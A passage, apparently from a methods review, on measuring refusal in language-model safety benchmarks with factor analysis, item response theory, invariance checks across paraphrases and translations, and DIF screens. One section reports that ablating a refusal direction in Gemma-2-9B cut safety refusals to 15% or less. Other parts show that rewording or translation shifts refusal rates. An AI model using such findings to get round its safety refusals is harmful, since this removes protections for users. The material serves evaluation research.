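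The method also overcounts factors when items far outnumber models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied a version of it to 5,055 items and 134 models and got an upper bound of 22 factors, although their other evidence pointed to two or three.

Random variation in the answers can instead hide a real factor. Zhang and colleagues simulated answers driven by one known factor. The first component captured 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty. A small first eigenvalue may therefore mean only that the researcher sampled too few answers.

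### Predicting answers the fit has not seen

The next step is to fit item-response curves with different numbers of factors and compare how well they predict. With several factors, the curve becomes

P(refusal) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − c)

where each θ is a separate tendency of the language model, each a is the item's discrimination on that tendency, and c sets how hard the item is overall. In an exploratory fit, every item may depend on every factor. In a confirmatory fit, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor and sets all the other discriminations to zero.

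Adding factors always allows a closer fit to the data used for fitting, so the versions have to be compared on held-out data. Stewart and colleagues hid a random 20% of the verdicts, fitted each version to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the fitted version assigned to the actual verdict. Always predicting a 67% chance of a pass would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The last column of the table converts each log-loss back into a typical value of p (the geometric mean).

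| Version | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, equal discriminations | 0.330 | 71.9% |
| One factor, free discriminations | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One factor, free discriminations and a floor | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Two to ten exploratory factors | 0.282 to 0.287 | about 75% |
| Three factors, by type of request | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Three factors, by type of request, equal discriminations | 0.263 | 76.9% |
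| Seven factors, by kind of harm | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The "floor" is a minimum chance of passing an item, no matter how incautious the model is. The three types of request are direct requests (199 items), contextual requests inside a longer scenario (99), and requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100). Separating the three types reduced the log-loss from 0.322, the best result with one factor, to 0.258, with a reduction in all five splits.

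The second row of the table is hard to trust. A curve with free discriminations can take any shape that one with equal discriminations can, so it should fit the training data at least as well, but it fitted much worse. Subtracting the AIC penalty of 2 per parameter from the published values leaves a training misfit of about 24,050 with free discriminations and 16,200 with equal ones. The fitting procedure evidently missed the best solution, so comparing 0.470 with 0.258 would exaggerate the case for several factors. Comparing only models with equal discriminations avoids the problem, and three factors still do clearly better there (0.263 against 0.330).

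A second weakness is that the training data included other answers from the models that gave the hidden verdicts, and often answers from closely related models. An extra factor could improve the predictions partly by capturing a pattern that related models share, such as one common to OpenAI's models. Hiding all the answers of some models is a harder test, and hiding all the models of one developer would be harder still.

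### What separates the HarmBench items

The factors are only partly correlated, so merging them loses information. Direct and contextual refusal correlated at 0.785, contextual and copyright at 0.603, and direct and copyright at 0.451. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright correlates less with the other two because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A model can therefore pass without having declined anything.

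They then removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison. Two factors, direct and contextual, still predicted better than one in all five splits, but only slightly. The log-loss was 0.278 with two factors and 0.293 with one, which correspond to typical probabilities of 75.7% and 74.6% for the observed outcomes. They conclude that some structure remains, but do not claim that direct and contextual refusal are two distinct constructs.

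This small difference is a reason for caution when comparing framings. A contextual item wraps a request in a scenario, much as a reframed prompt does, and models rank similarly but not identically on contextual and direct items. If the 81 models were independent, sampling error would give the correlation of 0.785 a range of about 0.68 to 0.86. Related models make the range wider. The evidence is indirect, however, because the contextual items also contain different requests from the direct ones. A direct test would put the same requests in both forms.

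The number of factors is also uncertain. Using seven factors based on the kind of harm predicted the results as well as using three based on the type of request. Stewart and colleagues prefer three because that version needs fewer parameters. Their data do show that one factor is too few for these models and judges.

### How a mixed score creates false differences

A score that mixes several tendencies can make sound items look biased. For example, a test might have 200 direct items and 100 copyright items. Models from developer A refuse 85% of the direct items and 40% of the copyright items, while models from developer B refuse 65% and 80%. Both have an overall rate of 70%, so an analyst who matches models on the total will treat them as equally likely to refuse. Every direct item will then look biased because A's models refuse it 20 percentage points more often, and every copyright item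 will look biased because B's models refuse it 40 points more often, although no item is faulty.

Stewart and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in HarmBench. They compared the OpenAI models with the Anthropic models using a Mantel-Haenszel screen, which compares groups only within bands of similar estimated ability. They simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and set the cutoff so that only 5% of those datasets contained any difference above it. In the real data, 13 items exceeded the cutoff when they matched models on the single score, but only one did when they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright scores. A second method, based on logistic regression, flagged 17 items and 2 items, respectively.

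The fall from 13 to 1 does not prove that the developers' models behave alike. Matching on the narrower scores can hide a real difference, because those scores come from the same items that the screen tests. For example, if Anthropic's models were stricter than OpenAI's on every copyright item, matching on the copyright score would hide that difference. Stewart and colleagues give this warning, and add that models from the same developer are not independent, which may have inflated the original 13.

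Their looser results, which use a separate 5% cutoff for each item, also suggest that something remains. About 20 of the 398 items should exceed their cutoffs by chance, but 94 did under the single score and 50 did under the three narrower scores. Matching within seven kinds of harm left two items above the strict cutoff, both about cybercrime.

They also compared 48 closed models with 33 open-weight ones. The closed models averaged a 77.6% pass rate and the open-weight models 50.7%, but no item exceeded the strict cutoff under any score.

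The same reasoning applies to wordings. If a translation lowers copyright refusals but doesn't change direct refusals, a test that matches on the total score will flag items of both kinds. So the dimensionality check has to come before the search for faulty items.

### Three factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for factors among whole benchmarks. They fitted a separate curve to each of eight benchmarks, which gave each of 134 models eight scores, and factor-analysed the scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. A perfect fit is 1, and by convention the index should reach 0.95. The table shows how the benchmarks grouped.

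| Factor, as named in the study | Benchmark | What it rewards | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model |
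| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Learned text-similarity measure |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Phrase matching |

Five benchmarks that all reward refusing harmful requests ended up on three factors. The main factor, refusal strictness, correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm but was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01.

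The factor names deserve some suspicion, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call them summaries, "not necessarily validated constructs". The benchmarks group by scoring method about as well as they group by content. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, like much of HarmBench, yet it shares a factor with the only other benchmark scored by phrase matching. Perhaps that factor partly reflects how often models use the listed phrases when they refuse. Scoring all the saved answers with the same judge would help settle this.

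Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, the reversed benchmark, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Much of what HarmBench measures across these models is therefore a general readiness to refuse, which its name doesn't convey. Measuring whether models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones requires both kinds of prompt, but simply averaging the two benchmarks' scores would partly cancel them out because they move in opposite directions.

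Giving each benchmark a single score assumes that it measures one thing, which Stewart and colleagues' results call into question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore also fitted all 5,055 items at once and predicted the answers of models left out of the fitting. Adding a second factor improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The two-factor model had the best BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. They consider at least two factors well established and a third a modest addition.

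### Refusal directions inside one model

While these studies compare models, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked inside individual models in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They took eleven categories of prompt that a model might decline, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a human being. For each category, they used difference in means to compute a refusal direction from 32 such prompts and 32 harmless ones.

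In Google's Gemma-2-9B, directions computed from different categories of prompts typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.92 between hate speech and crime, but −0.06 between incomplete questions and prompts that models wrongly refuse. Directions computed from different prompts of the same category had similarities above 0.95, so small samples don't explain the differences between categories. Removing one safety direction reduced refusals to 15% or less in the safety and content categories, but refusals stayed between 34% and 45% for incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanising requests.

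Adding the directions had more uniform effects. At high strength, each of the eleven made Gemma refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless, and Joad and colleagues describe them as a shared control knob. But the effects look alike partly because the strength they chose pushed refusal close to 100%. At a lower strength of 60, Gemma refused 47% of the harmless prompts with the direction from incomplete questions, and all of them with the direction from either hate speech or crime.

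The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave. The direction from humanising questions made it say it was only an AI, and the direction from incomplete questions usually made it say it didn't understand. A score that records only whether Gemma refused doesn't distinguish these answers.

Since the categories also differ in subject matter, the directions might have reflected topics rather than kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues first labelled the topics and found that every category covered many of them. Then they had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts used to build a direction, keeping each prompt's topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. They rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts, and counted the answers that gave the intended reason.

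| Rewriting | Intended reason | Unsteered | Steered with the rebuilt direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to capability | Cannot do it | 6 | 26 |
| Safety to incomplete | Does not understand | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported medium | Cannot do it | 6 | 5 |
| Incomplete to safety | Harmful | 26 | 33 |
| Capability to safety | Harmful | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported medium to safety | Harmful | 26 | 30 |

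Joad and colleagues count four of the six rewritings as successes and conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. Only the first change is large. The increases of four to seven answers out of 50 could easily be due to chance, and two rewritings did not have the intended effect. The experiment shows that topic alone doesn't determine the direction, but the broader conclusion needs more prompts and a comparison with the original directions on the same 50 requests.

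One of their examples shows how paraphrasing could change what a prompt measures without changing its score. A question about erasing evidence from a crime scene drew a refusal on safety grounds, while a vaguer version, about how to "get rid of the stuff at the place before they come", drew a request for clarification. Their refusal classifier sometimes counts requests for clarification as refusals, so both versions could count as passes. The second pass would then reflect how a model handles unclear questions, and the rewording would have moved the item from one factor to another.

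### Factors and directions are different things

A factor describes which scores vary together across models, while a direction describes how one model's activations differ between prompts, so neither determines the other. Evidence for one therefore doesn't confirm or refute the other, although Zhang and colleagues, who found one dominant factor in the multilingual MultiJail prompts, write that interpretability research showing a single refusal direction independently validates their result.

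The number of factors in refusal scores can differ from the number of internal directions that models use to refuse. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so a factor analysis of limb lengths would find one strong factor for size, even though arms and legs are separate limbs. Similarly, every model might handle weapons and hate speech through separate directions, but the refusal scores would still form a single factor if developers who train hard against one also train hard against the other. Conversely, all models might refuse through one direction, but the scores would form several factors if developers set different thresholds for different topics.

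Joad and colleagues' eleven directions don't show that a benchmark needs eleven scores, because a claim about ranking models needs evidence from many models. Finding one factor across models also wouldn't show that a steering vector acts on all refusals alike. Showing that requires tests inside the model being steered.

### When the expected factors do not appear

The personality questionnaires mentioned earlier are an example of outright configural failure. In their 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues gave models 100 short descriptions of people to imitate, so that the answers would vary. The models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. The CFI of the five-factor model was at most 0.58, yet Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, which alone would suggest a good test. Because the five-factor model failed even within a single language model's answers, Sühr and colleagues could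 not compare loadings between groups. Later studies with more models reached similar results. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models and found that four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

Fit indices need a human baseline, though. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that human data often fail these tests as well, and in Sühr and colleagues' comparison, human answers to a similar questionnaire reached only 0.71. A stable set of factors also doesn't guarantee that a test measures behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. Five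 factors appeared consistently in both halves of the data, although the strict confirmatory CFI was only 0.528. One factor was guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests. Models' self-reported guardedness correlated at −0.14 with how guarded human raters found the models' answers. This is a reason to score refusal from models' behaviour rather than their self-reports.

### Repeating the check in each wording

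Neither Stewart and colleagues nor Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested reworded versions of the same prompts. Their results are direct evidence about the factors behind particular benchmarks, but not about whether the same factors appear after paraphrase or translation. A researcher can test this by fitting the grouping found in the original wording to each new wording separately, letting the loadings differ. If the factors hold, the grouping should predict held-out answers in each new wording better than a single factor does, and about as well as any rival grouping.

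The pattern of loadings should also be similar. A common measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which Contreras used to compare the two halves of the data:

φ = Σλ₁λ₂ / √(Σλ₁² · Σλ₂²)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are an item's loadings on the same factor in the two wordings, and the sums run over the items. A φ of 0.95 or more usually counts as equivalence. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 in English. If a translation halves all of them, φ is still 1 because the coefficient ignores overall size, which suits the configural step. If the translation leaves the first two unchanged but reduces the others to 0.1 and 0, φ falls to 0.79, and the last two items no longer belong with the first two.

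Items can group the same way in both languages even when the underlying factors differ. English refusals might form one factor and Swahili refusals another, with different models scoring highest on each. Because every model answers in both languages, the researcher can fit the two factors together and estimate their correlation. A correlation near 1 suggests a common construct, while 0.6 would mean that much of what makes a model cautious in one language doesn't carry over to the other.

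If only a few items don't fit, removing them may fix the test. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) does this when comparing people's answers to a personality questionnaire with those of models that imitate them, and repeats the check for each model and each kind of background information. When the models received only demographic details, Gemma 4 passed with all items included, DeepSeek V4-Flash passed after one item about openness was removed, and Qwen 3.5 Plus needed further removals. Qwen failed the check when it received the results of psychological experiments instead.

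If a refusal test drops different items in different wordings, its scores are no longer comparable across wordings, so the researcher has to remove an item from every wording if it fails in one. Each removal also narrows what the score covers and makes the remaining items look better on the data used to select them. The researcher should therefore record which kinds of request were removed and confirm the shortened test on models that were not used in the selection.

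## Comparing loadings and intercepts across wordings and languages

Once the same items group together in every wording, the researcher can compare their loadings and intercepts by holding them equal across wordings and checking how much worse the factor model fits. If the model fits almost as well with equal loadings as with loadings estimated separately for each wording, the loadings are probably similar.

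### Adding constraints one at a time

For a refusal test with an original wording and a translation, the steps are as follows.

1. Fit the same grouping of items in both wordings and leave every loading and intercept free. Because θ has no natural unit, set its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in each wording.
2. Make each item's loading equal in the two wordings. The shared loadings now supply a common unit, so let the variance of θ in the translation take whatever value fits best.
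3. Make each item's intercept equal as well, and free the mean of θ in the translation. Its estimate is the difference in average caution between the wordings.
4. Make the error variances equal.

The intercept step succeeds only if one change in average θ explains the changes in all the items. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and refusals fall by 10, 10 and 5 percentage points in translation. A drop of 0.5 in average θ predicts exactly these changes, so equal intercepts fit perfectly. If refusals fall by 0, 0 and 25 points instead, the total is the same but no single drop in average θ fits all three items. The step would also pass a faulty translation that happened to lower the intercepts by 10, 10 and 5 points, because the refusal rates would be the same as if the models' average θ had dropped.

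To compare the fit, researchers start with the chi-square statistic, χ², which grows with the mismatch between the factor model and the data. If the model is right, χ² is about equal to its degrees of freedom (df), so χ² − df measures the excess misfit. Researchers can test whether χ² rises more than chance would explain, but *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* notes that critics object to this test's sensitivity to sample size. In a very large sample, even a trivial difference in loadings is statistically significant.

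Many researchers therefore look at the change in the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The subscript 0 marks a baseline in which all the items are unrelated. In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold examined 20 fit indices on simulated data from two groups and recommended the change in CFI as one of three to use. Their critical value, a fall of more than 0.01, became the standard sign that a constraint is wrong. In 2007, Chen used simulations to develop a fuller rule for samples of more than 300. Under this rule, loadings differ if the CFI falls by more than 0.01 and either the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 or the SRMR rises by more than 0.03. The RMSEA measures excess misfit per degree of freedom, and the SRMR measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. The 0.01 limit on the CFI also applies to intercepts.

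The refusal studies described so far included at most 192 models, well short of 300. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reviews simulations that used a stricter CFI cutoff of 0.002. In those simulations, 400 respondents were enough to detect only large departures from invariance, while 800 gave adequate power. A small change in CFI among 80 related language models is therefore weak evidence that loadings or intercepts are equal.

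### Reading a fit table

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*. They told GPT-4o-mini to impersonate British men and women of various ages and answer 25 statements about their confidence with computers and communication technology. They then tested invariance between the simulated men and women, and separately between 331 real people and 331 simulated people of the same ages and genders. The model was imitating people, so the results are not evidence about refusal, but the table is interpreted the same way.

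| Step | df | CFI, simulated men and women | Change | CFI, real and simulated people | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All free | 520 | .954 | | .953 | |
| Equal loadings | 539 | .953 | −.001 | .937 | −.016 |
| Equal intercepts | 558 | .932 | −.021 | .906 | −.031 |
| Equal error variances | 583 | .931 | −.001 | .819 | −.087 |

Each step adds 19 degrees of freedom. Equating 25 loadings adds 25 constraints but frees six factor variances, and equating 25 intercepts adds another 25 constraints but frees six factor means.

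Between simulated men and women, constraining the loadings to be equal barely changed the fit, but constraining the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI from .953 to .932, about twice the usual limit. A researcher could therefore compare how steeply confidence falls with age in the two groups, but could not tell which group is more confident on average. The excess misfit rose by about 41%, from 612 to 866. The drop in CFI looks small because the index divides excess misfit by the baseline misfit, which is roughly 12,900.

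The small fall in the last step, from .932 to .931, can't establish strict invariance, because that step keeps the constraints of the earlier ones, and the step for equal intercepts had already failed. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge "limited evidence" for equal intercepts, yet they count invariance across gender as supported, and their abstract describes it as full. Under the limit of .010 that they set themselves, their results support invariance only for the loadings.

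The loadings already differ between real and simulated people. The CFI fell by .016, which is over its limit, while the RMSEA rose by .012, which is within its limit. Cipriani and colleagues describe this as partial support for equal loadings. However, the SRMR rose from .024 to .092, more than twice the increase Chen's rule allows, so under that rule the loadings count as different.

An earlier test in the same paper, with a questionnaire about climate change, had a CFI of .894 before any loadings or intercepts were held equal. By the usual standards, the grouping of items fits poorly, so the later steps lack a sound baseline.

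The CFI can barely change when a test contains faulty items, even in a large sample. In *Examining Appropriacy of CFI and TLI Cutoff Value in Multiple-Group CFA Test*, Khademi, Wells and colleagues (2023) simulated a test of 40 yes-or-no items and made four or eight of them harder for one of two groups. The changes made the expected total scores of equally able people in the two groups differ by half a point. The average CFI fell by more than 0.01 in only one of 108 combinations of settings, and by 0.003 or less in nearly all the others. In one condition with 1,000 simulated people per group, the CFI fell by 0.001, but a Mantel-Haenszel test of each item flagged each of the eight altered items in at least 72% of the simulated datasets and the other items in about 2%.

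Half a point out of 40 is 1.25 percentage points. That difference may not matter when comparing overall refusal rates, but it matters more when identifying which prompts work differently or planning to reuse a few of them in a shorter test.

### What yes-or-no answers cannot separate

Single verdicts of refused or not refused cause a further difficulty. Psychometricians often treat such a verdict as the visible result of a hidden, continuous response. In the notation of Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, with the intercept set to zero, the hidden response is

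Y* = λθ + ε

and the respondent passes the item if Y* exceeds a threshold τ. If the error ε has standard deviation s, the probability of a refusal depends only on

(λθ − τ) / s

Doubling λ, τ and s together leaves every probability unchanged. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the item is weakly related to caution or that the answers to it are noisy.

For this reason, researchers cannot test loadings on their own with yes-or-no items. If they force λ to be equal in two wordings but leave τ and s free, changes in τ and s can reproduce the original curves exactly. The model with equal loadings is then equivalent to the model with everything free, as Tse and colleagues explain, drawing on Millsap and Yun-Tein (2004) and Wu and Estabrook (2016). Researchers usually equate loadings and thresholds in one step instead.

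Item response theory avoids the problem by fixing the size of the error. Apart from a constant, the discrimination a is λ/s and the difficulty b is τ/λ. An analyst can still test whether the discrimination is equal across wordings, but if it isn't, the analyst can't tell from the data whether the loading or the size of the error changed.

Noise alone can change a refusal rate. Tse and colleagues simulated easy items with a loading of 0.6, an error variance of 0.64 and a threshold of −0.59. If θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, 72% of respondents pass such an item. Multiplying the error variance by 2.25, the largest increase they tried, while keeping θ, the loading and the threshold the same lowers this to 67%. When three of the ten items had this extra noise in one group, an ordinary comparison of average scores falsely found a difference between groups in up to 18% of simulated datasets,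 rather than the intended 5%.

Extra noise moves refusal rates towards 50%. A translation that only made answers more erratic would therefore make a model that usually refuses look less cautious and one that seldom refuses look more cautious. Tse and colleagues conclude that comparing average yes-or-no scores requires equal error variances as well as equal loadings and thresholds. Equal values of a and b meet this requirement, because a already reflects the noise.

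Grading answers on three or more levels, such as full refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, lets researchers test loadings separately because the extra thresholds fix the scale of the hidden response. But estimating these thresholds takes more respondents.

### One prompt in three wordings

Changes in difficulty and changes in discrimination affect comparisons between models differently. In this example, the original wording of a refusal prompt is the earlier item, with a = 1.5 and b = 0. Rewording X raises b to 0.8, and rewording Y is the flatter wording from before, with a = 0.5. The table gives the probability that a cautious model and an incautious model each refuse.

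| | Original | Rewording X | Rewording Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model (θ = 1) | 82% | 57% | 62% |
| Incautious model (θ = −1) | 18% | 6% | 38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 64 | 51 | 24 |

Rewording X still separates the two models well, but under rewording Y most of the gap disappears.

As long as a is positive and both models answer the same wording, the more cautious model has the higher expected refusal rate. With a limited number of prompts, though, the observed order can be wrong. Suppose a test has ten prompts that all behave like this one, with independent answers. The incautious model refuses more often than the cautious one in about 0.025% of tests with the original wording, about 0.1% with rewording X, and 9% with rewording Y. With rewording Y, the two models tie in another 9% of tests.

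Rewording Y can also reverse the expected order if the two models answer different wordings, as when someone compares one model's published results in English with another's in Thai. The cautious model refuses 62% of the time under rewording Y, while a model with θ = 0.5 refuses 68% of the time under the original.

The loss of precision is larger than the gap suggests. The information that an item provides about θ is

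I = a² · P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of refusal. At θ = 0 this equals 0.56 in the original wording and 0.06 under rewording Y, so it takes nine prompts of type Y to measure an average model as precisely as one original prompt. A researcher who knows that b rose to 0.8 can allow for it when estimating θ. Knowing that a fell to 0.5 allows a correct estimate too, but it cannot restore the lost precision.

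### Difficulty and discrimination in eleven languages

The most direct evidence about which kind of change translation usually causes comes from tests of ability. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 open-weight models the 250 mathematics problems in MGSM in eleven languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, in seven languages. They fitted item-response curves separately in each language and compared the parameters.

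On MGSM, difficulty was far more consistent across languages than discrimination. Dhar and colleagues measured consistency with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language puts the items in the same order. It was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. With m languages and an average rank correlation of ρ between pairs of them,

W = (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

so completely unrelated orderings in eleven languages would still give a W of about 0.09. The average correlations make the contrast plainer: 0.48 for difficulty and only 0.10 for discrimination. Knowing which problems best separate strong from weak models in English is of almost no help in predicting which ones do so in another language.

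Discrimination is hard to estimate, so the low correlation between languages might reflect noise. To check, Dhar and colleagues split the models randomly into two halves and estimated discrimination from each half in the same language. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.76 for all the models together, and correcting for it raises the correlation between languages only from 0.10 to about 0.14. The check is weaker if both halves contain variants of the same few base models, because the halves would then share those models' peculiarities. Still, estimation error alone is unlikely to explain why the correlation is so much lower between languages than within one.

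Even difficulty, the more stable parameter, changed for many individual items. Dhar and colleagues compared each translation with English, using anchor items to adjust for the language being harder overall. On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested items showed DIF, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. On MMLU, the average was 31.8%, with a high of 69% for Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the typical change in difficulty shifted the probability of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points for items flagged for DIF.

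These percentages cover only DIF in difficulty. Dhar and colleagues did not test individual items for DIF in discrimination because discrimination varied too much for them to find a set of stable anchor items. The share of items with either kind of DIF may therefore be higher.

They also suggest that scientific questions are less affected by translation than others, but their results conflict. The order of difficulty was more consistent in science and medicine, with an average W of 0.65 against 0.56 in the other subjects. Yet science and mathematics questions had the highest rate of DIF (45.1%), and humanities questions had the lowest (23.5%). Items can keep roughly the same order while their difficulties change a lot, so a high W does not show that intercepts are equal.

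Zhang and colleagues assume that each prompt has the same discrimination in every language. The MGSM results make this doubtful, so anyone who fits the same kind of curve to refusals should compare it with a version in which discrimination can vary by language.

The results also matter for shortening a benchmark. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the MMLU items in one language and used them to rank new models in another. The ranking correlated with the full test at 0.88 when they selected items by difficulty alone, and at 0.78 when they also used discrimination. On MGSM, the selection method made little difference. Refusal prompts chosen because they discriminate best in English may therefore discriminate less well once translated.

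The percentages themselves may not carry over. A mathematics problem has the same correct answer in every language, and a model that misunderstands it usually gets it wrong. But a model that misunderstands a harmful request may refuse, comply or produce nonsense, and the score depends on how a judge labels the response. Refusals also depend on safety training, which may cover some languages and some kinds of harm much better than others. The study also included only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may handle the languages more evenly.

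### Separating wording from language

Comparing one English version with one Spanish version can't show whether a difference comes from the language or from the particular words. Testing more than one wording in each language can separate the two. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) did this in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Five models answered the official English, Spanish and French versions four times each, with every statement in a separate conversation.

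Some scores changed a great deal between languages. On the economic axis, where lower numbers are further left, GPT-3.5 scored −5.65 in English and −0.87 in French, while Qwen-2.5 scored −6.28 and −5.96. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and either of the other languages, depending on the language and the axis.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with machine translations of the English. Finally, they paraphrased the questionnaire in all three languages by machine-translating each version into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic score in Spanish was above or below its score in English.

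| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation, official English | Both languages paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

The pattern was mostly the same with the new translation. Across the five models, the differences from the English scores correlated at 0.94 with those from the official translation, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that the official translation is not the sole cause of the pattern. That conclusion is fair, but the two sets of differences are less independent than they seem, because both subtract the same English scores and any peculiarity of the English wording therefore affects both.

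Once the English was also paraphrased, GPT-3.5 no longer appeared to move right in Spanish, and four of the five models scored clearly further left in Spanish than in English, where only Mistral Large had done so before. The five models' average gap between Spanish and English went from +0.05 to −1.20. Much of this change seems to come from the English scores, because paraphrasing alone moved four models' English scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, which is as large as most of the differences between the languages.

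Other differences were more robust to paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 still scored further right in French than in English, though the gap shrank from 4.78 points to 2.59, and its gap on the social axis hardly changed. These differences are more likely to be effects of language, although two wordings per language are still few.

Correlations are a poor check on intercepts because they ignore any shift that moves all the answers together, and small shifts in the same direction add up in a total score. In English, the models' average answers to the original and paraphrased statements correlated at 0.92, which doesn't rule out different intercepts for the two wordings.

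Levy Yeyati and colleagues say they did not run a full test of invariance or isolate the effect of language. Five models are too few to estimate loadings. The paraphrased answers also came from separate sessions, and translating a statement into German and back can change its meaning. Their results suggest that wording and language can have effects of similar size.

The changes in ranking need a different explanation from the changes in level. If a questionnaire measures one factor and its loadings stay positive, changing the loadings and intercepts cannot reverse the expected order of two models that answer the same version, just as rewording Y could not. The reversals could come from random variation, since the five models had nearly equal scores on the English economic axis, all within 1.4 points of each other. They could also come from individual models answering particular statements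 unusually, or from positions that really differ by language.

For refusal, the same design would use at least two wordings of each request in every language. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues paraphrased the English requests, so the English wording probably doesn't explain why its rate was lower in Chinese. However, each request had only one Chinese translation. The quirks of individual translations should largely cancel out over 370 requests, but a habit of phrasing common to all of them would not. A second, independent set of Chinese translations would test for this.

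A few items can also account for much of the change between versions, which a total score doesn't show. In the political questionnaire, five of the 18 economic statements accounted for 57% of the total change between English and Spanish, counting changes in either direction.

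## Finding the prompts that behave differently

When a test fails the check for equal loadings or intercepts across wordings, some of its prompts behave differently when reworded, but the fit indices don't identify which ones. To find them, researchers test each prompt for differential item functioning (DIF) by comparing how often equally cautious models refuse it in two wordings. The main difficulties are deciding which models are equally cautious and finding enough of them.

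### Matching models before comparing them

A prompt's lower refusal rate in one language is not enough to show DIF, because models may refuse every prompt less often in that language. The researcher therefore has to compare models at the same level of the construct, usually those with the same score on the other prompts.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, note that this matching score serves as an anchor, even if the researcher never names one. If translation has changed several of the prompts that make up the score, the researcher will match models that aren't alike, and sound prompts can look faulty.

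Random error in the score can also bias the comparison. Suppose models are less cautious in Thai than in English. A model that refuses seven of ten prompts in Thai is then more likely to have scored that high by chance than one that refuses seven in English. Among models with the same score, those tested in Thai will be slightly less cautious on average, so a prompt that works the same way in both languages will seem to have shifted. A longer matching test reduces this bias. The bias would disappear if all the prompts had the same discrimination and the score included the prompt under test, but the discriminations of refusal prompts vary widely.

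### A Mantel-Haenszel test with 120 models

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares two groups' refusals within bands of similar models, then pools the results across bands. Suppose a researcher suspects that rewording a prompt has changed how often similar models refuse it. Sixty models, chosen at random, answer the original, and 60 others answer the rewording. All 120 also answer the same anchor prompts, and the researcher uses those answers to sort them into three bands of 40, with 20 models from each group in every band. The table gives invented results.

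| Band | Original: refused / complied | Rewording: refused / complied | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least cautious | 12 / 8 | 8 / 12 | 2.25 |
| Middle | 16 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 2.67 |
| Most cautious | 19 / 1 | 17 / 3 | 3.35 |

The odds ratio is the odds of refusing the original divided by the odds of refusing the rewording. In the least cautious band, 12/8 divided by 8/12 is 2.25. To pool the bands, let A and B be the refusals and compliances for the original, C and D those for the rewording, and N the number of models in the band:

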